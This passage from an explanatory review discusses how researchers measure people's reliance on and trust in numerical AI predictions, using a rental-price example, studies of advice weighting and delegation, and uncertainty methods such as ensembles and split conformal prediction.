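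Three apartments are far too few to estimate the weight reliably. Researchers should also estimate it from cases other than those they use to judge the user. Otherwise they compare the user with a weight they chose after seeing the answers.

### Choosing, averaging and weighting

Most users do not know s_h, s_a or r. They might do better with a simple rule, such as always averaging, than with a weight based on a poor guess about who is more accurate. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, compared three strategies mathematically:

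- choosing whichever estimate seems more accurate
- averaging the two
- weighting them by their perceived accuracy

They assumed that both sources are unbiased and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. Let v be the ratio of the model's error variance to the user's, s_a² / s_h². The optimal weight on the prediction is 1 / (1 + v). A user who misjudges the ratio by a factor of p uses 1 / (1 + p × v) instead. When p is above 1, the user overrates their own accuracy relative to the model's.

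In the rental example, v is 40,000 / 90,000 = 0.44. The next table gives each strategy's typical error if r is 0.

| Strategy | User underrates themselves (p = 1/3) | User judges correctly (p = 1) | User overrates themselves (p = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | $200 | $200 | $300 |
| Averaging | $180 | $180 | $180 |
| Weighting | $178 | $166 | $192 |

In the last column, the user believes that the model's error variance is 1.33 times their own. A user who chooses between the two estimates will then keep their initial one and gain nothing from the model. A user who weights the two estimates makes the same misjudgement but still gives the model a weight of 0.43, so they lose much less accuracy.

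Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting two sources is better than choosing one, unless the sources differ greatly in accuracy and the user knows which is better but severely underestimates by how much. Weighting is also better than averaging when the sources differ at least moderately in accuracy and the user has a rough idea of the difference. With the example's spreads, weighting is still better than averaging if the user misjudges the variance ratio by 50 percent in either direction. Averaging is safer when the sources are about equally accurate or the user can't tell which is better.

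Another strategy is to average the two sources until one seems three times as accurate as the other, measured by error variance, and then use only that source. This did worse than weighting in a wide range of situations, mainly because users who misjudge the difference in accuracy switch to one source when they should have kept averaging.

These results favour weighting more than earlier research on combining many opinions did. Averaging often does better with many opinions because the errors in estimating a separate weight for each one add up, but a user with one prediction has only one ratio to judge. The results also depend on the assumption that errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging has a typical error of $204 in the rental example, slightly worse than choosing the model.

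### Giving advice too little weight

Bednarik and Schultze cite experiments in which people improved their estimates by taking advice but would have improved them more by weighting it optimally. If a person and their advisor are equally accurate and unbiased, the optimal weight on the advice is 0.5, whatever the correlation between their errors. The meta-analytic average is lower, at 0.39, but it includes advisors who were better or worse than the people they advised.

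The apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues allow a rougher comparison involving a statistical model. If we treat the average errors on ordinary apartments as error spreads ($331,000 for participants without the model and about $180,000 for the model), the optimal weight on the model's prediction is 0.77 if the two sets of errors are independent and 0.86 if their correlation is 0.3. Participants in the third experiment gave the model average weights of only 0.55 to 0.64. This comparison suggests under-reliance but doesn't measure it precisely, because the error figures come from a different experiment and the true correlation is unknown.

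People can underweight an algorithm even if they prefer it to a human advisor. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithms, but this does not show that they gave algorithms enough weight compared with their own estimates.

In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they doubted the AI. If rental users make the same mistake, telling them how inaccurate their own estimates are might help more than telling them how accurate the model is.

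Radiologists also gave AI too little weight in a 2023 working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists failed to account for the correlation between the AI's predictions and their own information. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

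### The right average on the wrong cases

A model's accuracy usually varies from apartment to apartment. It may predict rents well for ordinary two-bedroom flats but badly for converted boathouses. If the model estimates its error for each apartment, the user can adjust the weight based on that estimate. The next table assumes that r is 0 and s_h is $300.

| Model's error spread (s_a) | Optimal weight | Typical error with optimal weight |
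|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.90 | $95 |
| $200 | 0.69 | $166 |
| $300 | 0.50 | $212 |
| $400 | 0.36 | $240 |
| $600 | 0.20 | $268 |

The user should still move slightly toward a prediction that is half as accurate as their own estimate, because some of its errors cancel theirs. But giving it the weight of 0.69 that suits a good prediction would raise their typical error to $426, much higher than if they ignored it.

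An average weight can hide this mistake. Suppose half of the apartments are ordinary, with an s_a of $200, and half are unusual, with an s_a of $600. Three users each have an average weight of 0.45.

| User | Weight on ordinary apartments | Weight on unusual apartments | Typical error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows good predictions more | 0.69 | 0.20 | $223 |
| Treats all predictions alike | 0.45 | 0.45 | $260 |
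| Follows bad predictions more | 0.20 | 0.69 | $347 |

All three users have the same average as a user who relies on the model perfectly, yet the last would do better without the model. They differ in discrimination, the ability to tell good predictions from bad ones case by case.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found that people tend to behave like the second user. In its first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. They sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked, but they tended to give its predictions the same weight whether or not they did. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they had none, which increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

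In a second experiment, participants deviated from the algorithm more sensibly when they could see which features it used, but not how it combined them. This reduced prediction error by 25 percent. In a third experiment, participants were encouraged to stop averaging and to deviate only because of their private information, which reduced the error by 34 percent.

The rental example supports this advice. Suppose the model does not know about the bus depot outside, and the user knows that it lowers the rent by about $200. The user could subtract $200 from the prediction of $2,800 and answer $2,600. The right adjustment depends on how much the depot lowers the rent, so adjusting by a fixed share of the gap between the prediction and the user's first guess would be right only by chance.

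### Separating the wrong level of reliance from poor discrimination

A person may do badly with AI advice because they follow it too often or too rarely, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman) shows how to measure the loss from each separately in tasks where the person must choose between their own recommendation and the AI's.

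They developed it partly because the usual category-based labels can contradict each other. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to have relied on it too little. But when researchers count such a team's mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they label over-reliance.

Suppose a letting agent and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 listings is overpriced. The listings fall into three groups.

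| Group | Listings | AI is right | Agent is right | Agent follows the AI on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40 | 90% | 10% | 35 |
| Ordinary | 40 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Unusual | 20 | 20% | 80% | 5 |

We can apply the framework in five steps.

1. **Define the payoff.** The agent earns $1 for each correct final answer.
2. **Find the baseline.** Always following the AI would earn $64 on average, and never following it would earn $36. The baseline is the better of the two, $64.
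3. **Find the rational benchmark.** A rational decision-maker who knows these percentages would follow the AI on the simple and ordinary listings but not on the unusual ones, and would earn $76. This person follows the AI in 80 percent of disagreements, which is the appropriate level of reliance. Combining the two sources can therefore add at most $12 to the baseline.
4. **Find the loss from the wrong level of reliance.** The agent follows the AI on only 60 listings. A rational person limited to 60 would choose all the simple listings and half of the ordinary ones, and would earn $72. Following the AI too rarely therefore costs $4, or 33 percent of the possible $12. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss.
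5. **Find the loss from poor discrimination.** The agent follows the AI on some of the wrong listings and earns only $65. The remaining $7, or 58 percent of the possible gain, is discrimination loss.

The agent beats the baseline by $1, so the agent and the AI together do better than either alone. But that gain is only 8 percent of the possible improvement. Encouraging the agent to follow the AI more often would address the smaller of the two losses.

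Guo and colleagues measure both losses in payoffs because the same departure from the ideal level of reliance can reduce the payoff in one task and have no effect in another. For example, if the agent and the AI were equally unreliable on every listing, the agent would earn the same amount however often they followed the AI.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different kinds of AI assistance. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that they would have done better in every condition by always following it. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the participants' answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to finding out whether people and AI can do better together.

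The reanalysis also helps explain why participants who saw the AI's stated accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of influential words. The two groups had similar reliance loss, but those who saw the accuracy figure had lower discrimination loss.

The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used law school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations of the advice did not help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Making people more sceptical of the AI in general would therefore have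 addressed only the smaller problem.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), participants assessed whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation immediately, while others made their own assessment first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, participants who made their own assessment first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Having people answer first may therefore improve how often they follow an AI without helping them recognise when it is wrong.

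These estimates depend on what the rational decision-maker is assumed to know. A researcher can group similar cases and calculate how often each source is right in each group, as in the letting agent example. In the hotel study, however, nearly every review is unique. If the researcher treats each review as its own group, the rational decision-maker effectively knows the correct answer to every case in the data. This overstates how well anyone could have done and can make bad luck look like poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues used this benchmark for their main results, then repeated the analysis with groups of similar cases and reached the same conclusions.

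### From two recommendations to a number

Guo and colleagues leave continuous answers for future work. Their general approach of comparing payoffs with a baseline and a benchmark still applies to rents, but several parts of it assume that the user chooses between two recommendations.

| Part of the framework | Choice between two recommendations | Numerical estimate with squared error |
|---|---|---|
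| Payoff | reward for the chosen recommendation | minus the squared error |
| Level of reliance | share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI | average weight on the prediction |
| Baseline | better of always choosing one source | the same, or the best fixed weight |
| Rational benchmark | source with the higher expected payoff in each case | expected true value, given everything known about the case |
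| Benchmark at the person's level of reliance | best choice of cases on which to follow the AI | best set of weights with the same average |

The benchmark needs to change because someone who can blend two numbers may do better than someone who must choose between them. Ferrario proves that no method of choosing between predictions can have a lower average loss than picking the best prediction in every case. Under squared error, blending can achieve a lower loss than this. A benchmark based on a rational decision-maker who must choose would therefore be too low for estimating rents.

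To illustrate the numerical version, suppose the user from the rental example moves a quarter of the way toward every prediction. As before, half the apartments are ordinary, half are unusual, and r is 0. If we limit the benchmarks to weighted averages of the two numbers, we get the following results.

| Strategy | Weights on ordinary and unusual apartments | Expected squared error | Typical error |
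|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: always keep the initial estimate | 0 and 0 | 90,000 | $300 |
| User | 0.25 and 0.25 | 63,100 | $251 |
| Best weights that average 0.25 | 0.39 and 0.11 | 57,600 | $240 |
| Best weights | 0.69 and 0.20 | 49,800 | $223 |

The best weights would reduce the expected squared error by about 40,200. The user achieves 67 percent of this improvement, loses 19 percent by moving too little on average, and loses 14 percent by not distinguishing between the two kinds of apartment.

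How successful the user looks also depends on the baseline. The best fixed weight for this mix of apartments is 0.31, which gives a typical error of $249. The user does better than someone who always keeps their initial estimate, but no better than someone who always uses this weight.

Squared error penalizes an estimate that is $100 too high as much as one that is $100 too low. For a landlord, pricing too high may be worse, because an overpriced apartment can stand empty. Suppose each dollar of overpricing costs three times as much as each dollar of underpricing. The best price then has a 25 percent chance of being too high. With normally distributed errors and the example's original values (s_h = $300, s_a = $200 and r = 0.3), this price is $2,580, about $126 below the optimal weighted average of $2,706.

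A landlord who chose $2,580 would have a weight of advice of 0.45. A researcher comparing this with the optimal weight of 0.77 would call it under-reliance, although the landlord used the prediction perfectly. The downward adjustment of $126 does not depend on the gap between the initial estimate and the prediction, so no single weight can represent it. Researchers should therefore tell participants the rule for scoring errors and calculate the benchmark from the same rule. Amin and colleagues' division of gains and losses would not apply here either, because it holds for squared error and related measures but not for this kind of cost.

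### Judging the result or the decision

The weight of 0.77 is judged optimal before anyone knows the true rent. One could instead judge the user by the result. The true rent was $2,700, so the ideal weight in hindsight was 0.75. If the true rent had been $2,500, the ideal weight would have been 0.25.

The result of a single decision is a noisy measure of how good the decision was. If errors are normally distributed with the original spreads and correlation, then on about 37 percent of apartments, someone who moves a quarter of the way would come closer to the true rent than someone who uses the optimal weight. A researcher who judged each case by its result would therefore often favor the person who used the worse weight.

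Judging by results, however, requires no estimates of error spreads or correlations, and it measures what the user ultimately cares about. Luck also tends to cancel out over many cases. Average error over many apartments is therefore a good measure of performance, even though the error on one apartment is weak evidence of whether the user relied appropriately on that prediction.

Ferrario argues for a stricter use of results in settings such as medical diagnosis, where a good average can hide serious mistakes in individual cases. He compares the team's error in each case with the error of the closer prediction. This measures how much the team gained beyond always choosing the closer prediction, which is useful for evaluating a system. It is too demanding as a standard for a person's reliance, because nobody can know in advance which prediction will be closer.

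*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that people decide with limited information, and that a definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for this. Users may not know the expected errors, just as they may not know the true values. A researcher may know that s_a is $200 while the user has seen only three of the model's predictions. If the user then gives the model a weight of 0.5, the gap between 0.5 and 0.77 measures how much better they could have done with the researcher's knowledge, but it doesn't show that they reasoned badly. To test their reasoning, the researcher would have to tell participants how accurate both sources are, or calculate the best weight from the examples they saw.

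### When the true value is only a proxy

All these benchmarks assume that the recorded true value is the quantity the user was trying to estimate. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) show in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* how this assumption can make good judgement look like under-reliance. Models often predict an outcome that is easy to record, while people consider something broader. For example, a model may predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, while a judge also considers culpability and treats youth as a reason for leniency. If the judge overrides a high-risk score for a young defendant who is later arrested again, a standard measure counts the override as rejecting correct advice.

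Suppose a model predicts advertised rents, but tenants usually negotiate a discount of $100. A user who wants to know what a tenant will actually pay should aim $100 below the advertised rent. If the researcher uses advertised rents as the true values, this user will seem to underestimate rents and to give good predictions too little weight. If the researcher uses the rents that tenants pay, the model is biased upward by $100, and the user is right to correct for it.

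Guerdan and colleagues also note that past decisions can change the recorded outcome, as when a social worker's intervention prevents the harm that a model predicted. Similarly, an apartment may rent for $2,500 because an agent advertised it at that price, even if a tenant would have paid $2,700. The agent's low estimate would then look perfectly accurate when compared with the recorded rent.

Past decisions also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, and a letting agency has no final rent for an apartment it did not let. If the agency estimates s_a only from apartments it let, it may leave out many that the model overpriced. The estimated spread would then be too small and the calculated optimal weight too high, so a sensibly cautious user could appear to under-rely on the model.

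Guerdan and colleagues point out that typical laboratory tasks, such as predicting house prices or the nutrient content of food, mostly avoid the influence of past decisions. This makes appropriate reliance easier to measure, but a measure that works in the laboratory may fail in a workplace where the recorded outcome is only part of what people care about.

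## Stated trust and the choice to delegate

A low weight of advice may show that a user relied too little on a model, but it doesn't show why. The user may have thought the model was inaccurate, or that it was good but their own judgement was better. Researchers can investigate this by asking people what they think of the model. They can also make people choose whether to supply the number themselves or delegate the task to the model.

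### Trust questionnaires

The most common trust questionnaire in AI research, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, was written for automation. It has 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Researchers often reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all 12 into a single score.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted much better as two separate attitudes, trust and distrust, than as a single scale from one to the other, which did not fit. A person can therefore score high on both. For example, a letting agent might trust a rent model on ordinary flats but be wary of it on converted boathouses. A single average would put this agent near the middle, along with someone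 who has no opinion.

Many experiments use one question or a home-made list instead. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers rarely check the quality of such measures and can't easily compare their results across studies. But twelve statements are too many to repeat after every prediction, and *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* presents a tested short form.

Other studies measure whether people find a display useful. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021) evaluated a graph meant to show whether a regression model's prediction deserved trust. About 88 percent of users agreed that the graph let them judge when to trust a prediction, but only 34 percent agreed that it gave them all the information they needed to do so. These ratings measure whether people feel able to judge predictions, and people who feel able may still follow the worst ones.

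### What a rating means when the answer is a number

Suppose the user in the rental example rates their confidence in the $2,800 prediction as 4 out of 5. If the model had labelled a hotel review as fake, a researcher could interpret the 4 as a rough probability that the label was right. But a rent prediction is almost never exactly right, so the 4 may mean that the user expects it to be within $100 of the true rent, within $300, or just closer than their own guess. Two users who both expect an error of $200 may also give different ratings if $200 matters more to one of them.

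The rating may reflect something other than accuracy. In *Trust in Prediction Models* (2021), a small pilot study, participants based their trust partly on whether they understood the model, who had developed it and how it had performed in the past. Their trust typically fell when a prediction surprised them and often rose when it matched their expectations. A model whose prediction matches a user's mistaken guess may therefore get a higher rating than one whose prediction is more accurate. The $2,800 prediction was more accurate than the user's guess, but it may have seemed suspicious because it was $400 higher.

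### Asking how large the error will be

A question better suited to numerical predictions is "By how many dollars do you think the model's predictions are off, on average?" A researcher can compare the answer with the model's actual average error. By asking the same question about the user's own estimates, the researcher can also work out how much weight the user should give the model if the user's beliefs are correct.

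In the rental example, the user's errors have a standard deviation of $300 and the model's have a standard deviation of $200. If the errors are normally distributed, their average size is about $240 for the user and $160 for the model. Suppose the user believes that their own errors are smaller on average than the model's.

| | User's average error | Model's average error | Optimal weight on the prediction (r = 0.3) |
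|---|---|---|---|
| Actual errors | $240 | $160 | 0.77 |
| Errors the user expects | $160 | $240 | 0.23 |

The user's weight of 0.25 is far too low given the actual errors, but almost exactly right given what the user believes about them. Showing this user how accurate both sources have been might correct the weight. It would not help a user who already knew the correct figures and still moved only a quarter of the way.

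A researcher could also ask users how large an error they expect on each prediction, to see whether they expect larger errors on the apartments where the model's errors are larger. This would test discrimination without requiring users to act on their beliefs. The test needs many apartments, because one error of $100 doesn't prove that an expected error of $160 was wrong.

Few studies of numerical predictions have asked people how large they expect the errors to be. Two that did, by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Erlei and colleagues, asked about average errors at the end of the task and mainly compared people's beliefs about the model with their beliefs about themselves. Research on classification offers a closer match. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants estimated a system's accuracy after each round of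 image review, and the researchers compared these estimates with the actual accuracy. Participants who had given the system feedback gave lower estimates than those who had not.

In one experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), 818 people predicted students' percentile ranks on a maths test. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged in the first round thought, at the end of the experiment, that their own average error was smaller than the model's.

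They had little reason to think so. In the second round, where participants chose their method, those who relied on themselves were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone. The comparison is not exact because the groups were self-selected, but it suggests that telling people a model's error is not enough if they don't know their own.

People's beliefs about their accuracy relative to an AI's are somewhat related to their behaviour. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who thought they were better than an AI at spotting deception deviated further from its numerical scores (correlation 0.34).

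### Choosing between oneself and the model

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) made delegation experiments well known. In its experiments, people often chose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical model, especially after seeing the model make mistakes. They did so even when they had seen the model outperform the human.

When users choose whether to delegate, researchers can count their choices without setting a tolerance or cut-off, or using a ratio that becomes unstable when two numbers are close. Guo and colleagues' method of separating the wrong level of reliance from poor discrimination also applies directly, because the user must choose between two sources.

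The disadvantage of measuring delegation is that it hides partial use. A user who would have moved from $2,400 to $2,500 will probably keep $2,400 if the only alternative is the model's $2,800, and will then look the same as someone who ignores the model completely.

In another experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 participants had different options for using the model on the same forecasting task. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76 percent chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Another group saw every forecast and could use it as they liked. Their estimates differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for estimates made without seeing the forecasts. Most people who refuse to delegate may therefore still be willing to give a model considerable weight.

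In a later experiment, 47 percent of people chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, 71 percent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68 percent when the limit was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles does little to correct a bad forecast, so people seem to have wanted some control over the result. The share who delegate is therefore a poor measure of how accurate people think a model is.

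### Delegating house prices

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, used delegation to compare explanations of a model that predicted Dutch house prices. They randomly assigned 236 participants to one of four groups:

- no explanation
- importance scores, which show how much each feature contributed to the prediction
- a point counterfactual, which gives one set of changes to the house that would lower the predicted price by 50,000
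- an interval counterfactual, which gives ranges of feature values that would do so

The intervals in the last group are ranges for features such as floor area, not prediction intervals for the price.

Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses with the help of the model's predictions and any explanations. For another 20 houses, they estimated both the price and what the model would predict, without seeing its prediction. For each of the last 30 houses, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or have the AI do it. Larger errors reduced their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

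In the first block, participants with interval explanations estimated prices more accurately than those with no explanation. The other two explanations had no statistically significant effect. In the second block, no group was detectably better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. In the last block, participants who had seen interval explanations delegated significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, while the groups shown the other two explanations did not.

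This effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, which they did for half of the houses in the last block. For those houses, all four groups delegated more than half of the time, at similar rates. One possible reason is that people are less confident in their own estimate when they know less about a house, whatever they think of the model.

It is hard to tell whether the extra delegation was appropriate. Participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. But in the last block they priced only the houses they did not delegate, so the researchers could not know how accurately participants would have priced the others. Röber and colleagues also used a single model with fixed accuracy, so they could not rule out that interval explanations would increase delegation to a bad model just as much. They acknowledge that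 they would have to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the increased trust was warranted.

### Delegating forecasts with known errors

In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) solved the problem of missing estimates by asking users for their own estimates first. Their 611 participants played farmers who used sunshine, temperature and wind speed to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants received a useful rule of thumb for one crop but had to work out the other themselves.

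Participants studied 20 past cases that included the AI's predictions and errors, then practised on ten more with feedback. In each of ten paid rounds, they predicted the need of both crops and decided separately for each crop whether to replace their prediction with the AI's. They could not see the AI's prediction before choosing.

The researchers varied whether the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops or large systematic errors on one of them. They also varied the random, unpredictable part of the crops' water needs, which was either small in every round or usually zero but occasionally large. The next table shows how often participants delegated a crop for which the AI's predictions were the best possible.

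| Crop and random variation | AI also accurate on the other crop | AI inaccurate on the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy crop, large and rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, small and constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop, large and rare | 71% | 82% |

When the AI was accurate on both crops, it made the best possible predictions, so participants could not beat it in the long run and should have delegated every time. Its average error was about 2.5 units, while participants were off by about 8 to 9 units on the easy crop and 12 to 14 on the hard one. Yet they made about half of the predictions for the easy crop themselves.

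The AI's mistakes on one crop also affected whether people delegated the other, although the mistakes had no bearing on that crop. Every difference between the two columns was statistically significant except the one between 78 and 73 percent. The evidence is moderate, since the two results for the easy crop had p-values of 0.034 and 0.038 in a simple comparison.

Participants took accuracy into account in choosing what to delegate. When the AI made systematic errors on the easy crop, participants who were more accurate than the AI delegated only 10 to 20 percent of their predictions for that crop, while those who were less accurate delegated about 55 percent. A researcher needs to know both the participant's error and the AI's to make this comparison, because a delegation rate of 55 percent alone could be too high or too low.

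### Reasons to refuse other than distrust

People deciding whether to delegate compare the model with themselves, so their choice depends on self-confidence as well as trust. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports experiments in which people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises work by Logg and colleagues in which people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's.

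People may also accept a larger average error for a chance at a near-perfect answer. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes research by Dietvorst and Bharti in which people took this gamble by choosing their own predictions over an algorithm's. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation for why people override forecasts at work, where doing so can signal skill. An estate agent who always accepts the model's price may worry that the client will see no need for an agent.

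### Where trust and behaviour diverge

Erlei and colleagues found two cases in which participants' attitudes did not match their behaviour, both when random variation was large and rare. The AI's mistakes on the hard crop did not detectably change how accurate participants thought it was on the easy crop, but participants delegated the easy crop less. Its mistakes on the easy crop lowered participants' trust in the system as a whole, but participants delegated the hard crop more. This second result is less surprising given that the trust questionnaire asked about the whole system, while participants could delegate each crop separately.

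Patton also reviewed studies, mostly of automated aids and alarms, that measured both trust and behaviour. The correlation between the two averaged 0.15 and ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour between people. A published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

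People's use of an aid can also differ when their stated trust does not. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people a colour-identification aid whose reliability either rose from 50 to 100 percent or fell from 100 to 50 percent. Trust did not differ between the two groups, but people's use of the aid followed its reliability. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have missed this adjustment.

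Some studies call behaviour "trust", which obscures the difference between behaviour and stated trust. Röber and colleagues call delegation "demonstrated trust". *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), in which people guessed ages from photographs, measures trust by how far their guesses deviated from the model's predictions, although a larger deviation suggests less reliance on the model.

### Whether more trust is a good result

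Many studies treat an increase in trust as a success. The best argument for this is that people often underuse good models. In the first test-score experiment, participants who could adjust the model's forecasts chose it more often and made smaller errors as a result. Attitudes may also affect whether people keep using a model. In the experiment with 818 people, 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts went on to use the model alone, compared with 12 percent of those who had not.

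But this argument depends on the model being good. Suppose a new display persuades users to delegate 60 percent of rent estimates instead of 30 percent, without helping them choose which ones. If the user's errors have a standard deviation of $300 and the model's $200, the typical error falls from $274 to $245. If the model's errors instead have a standard deviation of $600, the typical error rises from $414 to $502. The increase in trust could be identical in both cases. Scharowski and colleagues argue that distrust is the right response to an untrustworthy system, so a display that makes people distrust a bad model has succeeded.

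Even with a good model, people can prefer a way of working that makes them less accurate. In the first round of the 818-person experiment, participants who could adjust the model's forecasts freely were more satisfied than those who had to use them unchanged, but made larger errors.

Higher trust is a reasonable goal when a researcher already knows that a model is good and that people underuse it. Otherwise, an experiment should include both an accurate and an inaccurate model. A useful explanation would widen the gap in trust between the two and make people delegate more to the accurate model without delegating more to the inaccurate one.

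## Uncertainty estimates for numerical predictions and how to check them

To rely more on a model's good predictions than on its bad ones, users need to know how wrong each prediction is likely to be. Nobody knows the error in advance, but developers can estimate its likely size and show that estimate beside the prediction.

### What to show beside a number

The next table gives four ways to show the uncertainty of the $2,800 rent prediction.

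| Display | In the rental example | What a user can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $200 | the typical size of the error |
| 80% prediction interval | $2,544 to $3,056 | a range that should contain the rent four times out of five |
| Full predictive distribution | a normal curve centred on $2,800 | the probability of any outcome, such as a 16% chance of a rent above $3,000 |
| Trustworthiness score | 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 | whether this prediction deserves more trust than others |

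The first three rows describe the same uncertainty if the errors are normally distributed. The 80 percent interval then extends 1.28 standard deviations in each direction. For other error distributions, a user could not work out the interval from the standard deviation alone.

Suppose a tenant can pay at most $3,000 and the predicted rent is $2,800, with the actual rent equally likely to be higher or lower. The prediction alone implies only that the apartment is more likely than not to be affordable. The probability that it is affordable is 84 percent if the standard deviation is $200, but 69 percent if it is $400, in which case the tenant might want to ask the landlord before visiting. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a clinician deciding whether a patient's measurement exceeds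 a treatment limit.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome. Collecting data on more apartments cannot eliminate it for a model that uses only floor area and number of bedrooms. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training data contain only two converted boathouses, adding more would improve the predictions for that kind of home. The boundary between the two types depends on the features, because adding a feature such as "faces a bus depot" lets the model predict some of the variation it could not explain before.

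Developers can estimate the two parts with an ensemble, a group of models that they train on the same task from different random starting points. Each model outputs a predicted rent and a variance. The total variance is then

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' predictions.

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. The three models in the next table each predict a standard deviation of $200.

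| Apartment | Three predictions | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flat | $2,700, $2,800, $2,900 | $200 | $82 | $216 |
| Boathouse | $2,300, $2,800, $3,300 | $200 | $408 | $455 |

The combined standard deviation is the square root of the summed variances, not the sum of the standard deviations. For the flat, the variances sum to 40,000 + 6,667 = 46,667, so the standard deviation is 216. Harris and colleagues treat the combined forecast as a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for the flat but a poor one for the boathouse, where the three forecasts form separate peaks.

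Training many models takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout needs less because it trains one neural network and repeats each prediction with different parts randomly switched off. Harris and colleagues warn that the resulting models may be too similar to show the full uncertainty. Even separately trained models can agree and all be wrong, because they learn from the same data.

The size of the epistemic part also depends on how researchers define it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) derives several estimates of it from ensembles. One treats each model in turn as the truth and averages the squared differences between all pairs of predictions, which gives twice the variance in the formula above.

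Researchers can check the total uncertainty against actual rents, but nobody observes the epistemic part separately. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that no scoring rule can guarantee honest estimates of epistemic uncertainty from observed outcomes.

### Split conformal prediction

A model's stated uncertainty may be wrong. Split conformal prediction instead measures the model's errors on cases held out from training. Applying it to rent predictions takes five steps.

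1. **Split the data.** Train the model on one part and set the other part aside for calibration.
2. **Measure the errors.** Predict the rent of each calibration apartment and record the absolute difference from the true rent.
3. **Sort the errors.** Suppose nine apartments give errors of $20, $50, $70, $90, $120, $150, $180, $240 and $400.
4. **Find the rank.** Add 1 to the number of errors, multiply by the target coverage and round up. For 80 percent, this is (9 + 1) × 0.80 = 8.
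5. **Build the interval.** Add the eighth smallest error, $240, to the new prediction and subtract it. The interval is $2,800 ± $240, or $2,560 to $3,040.

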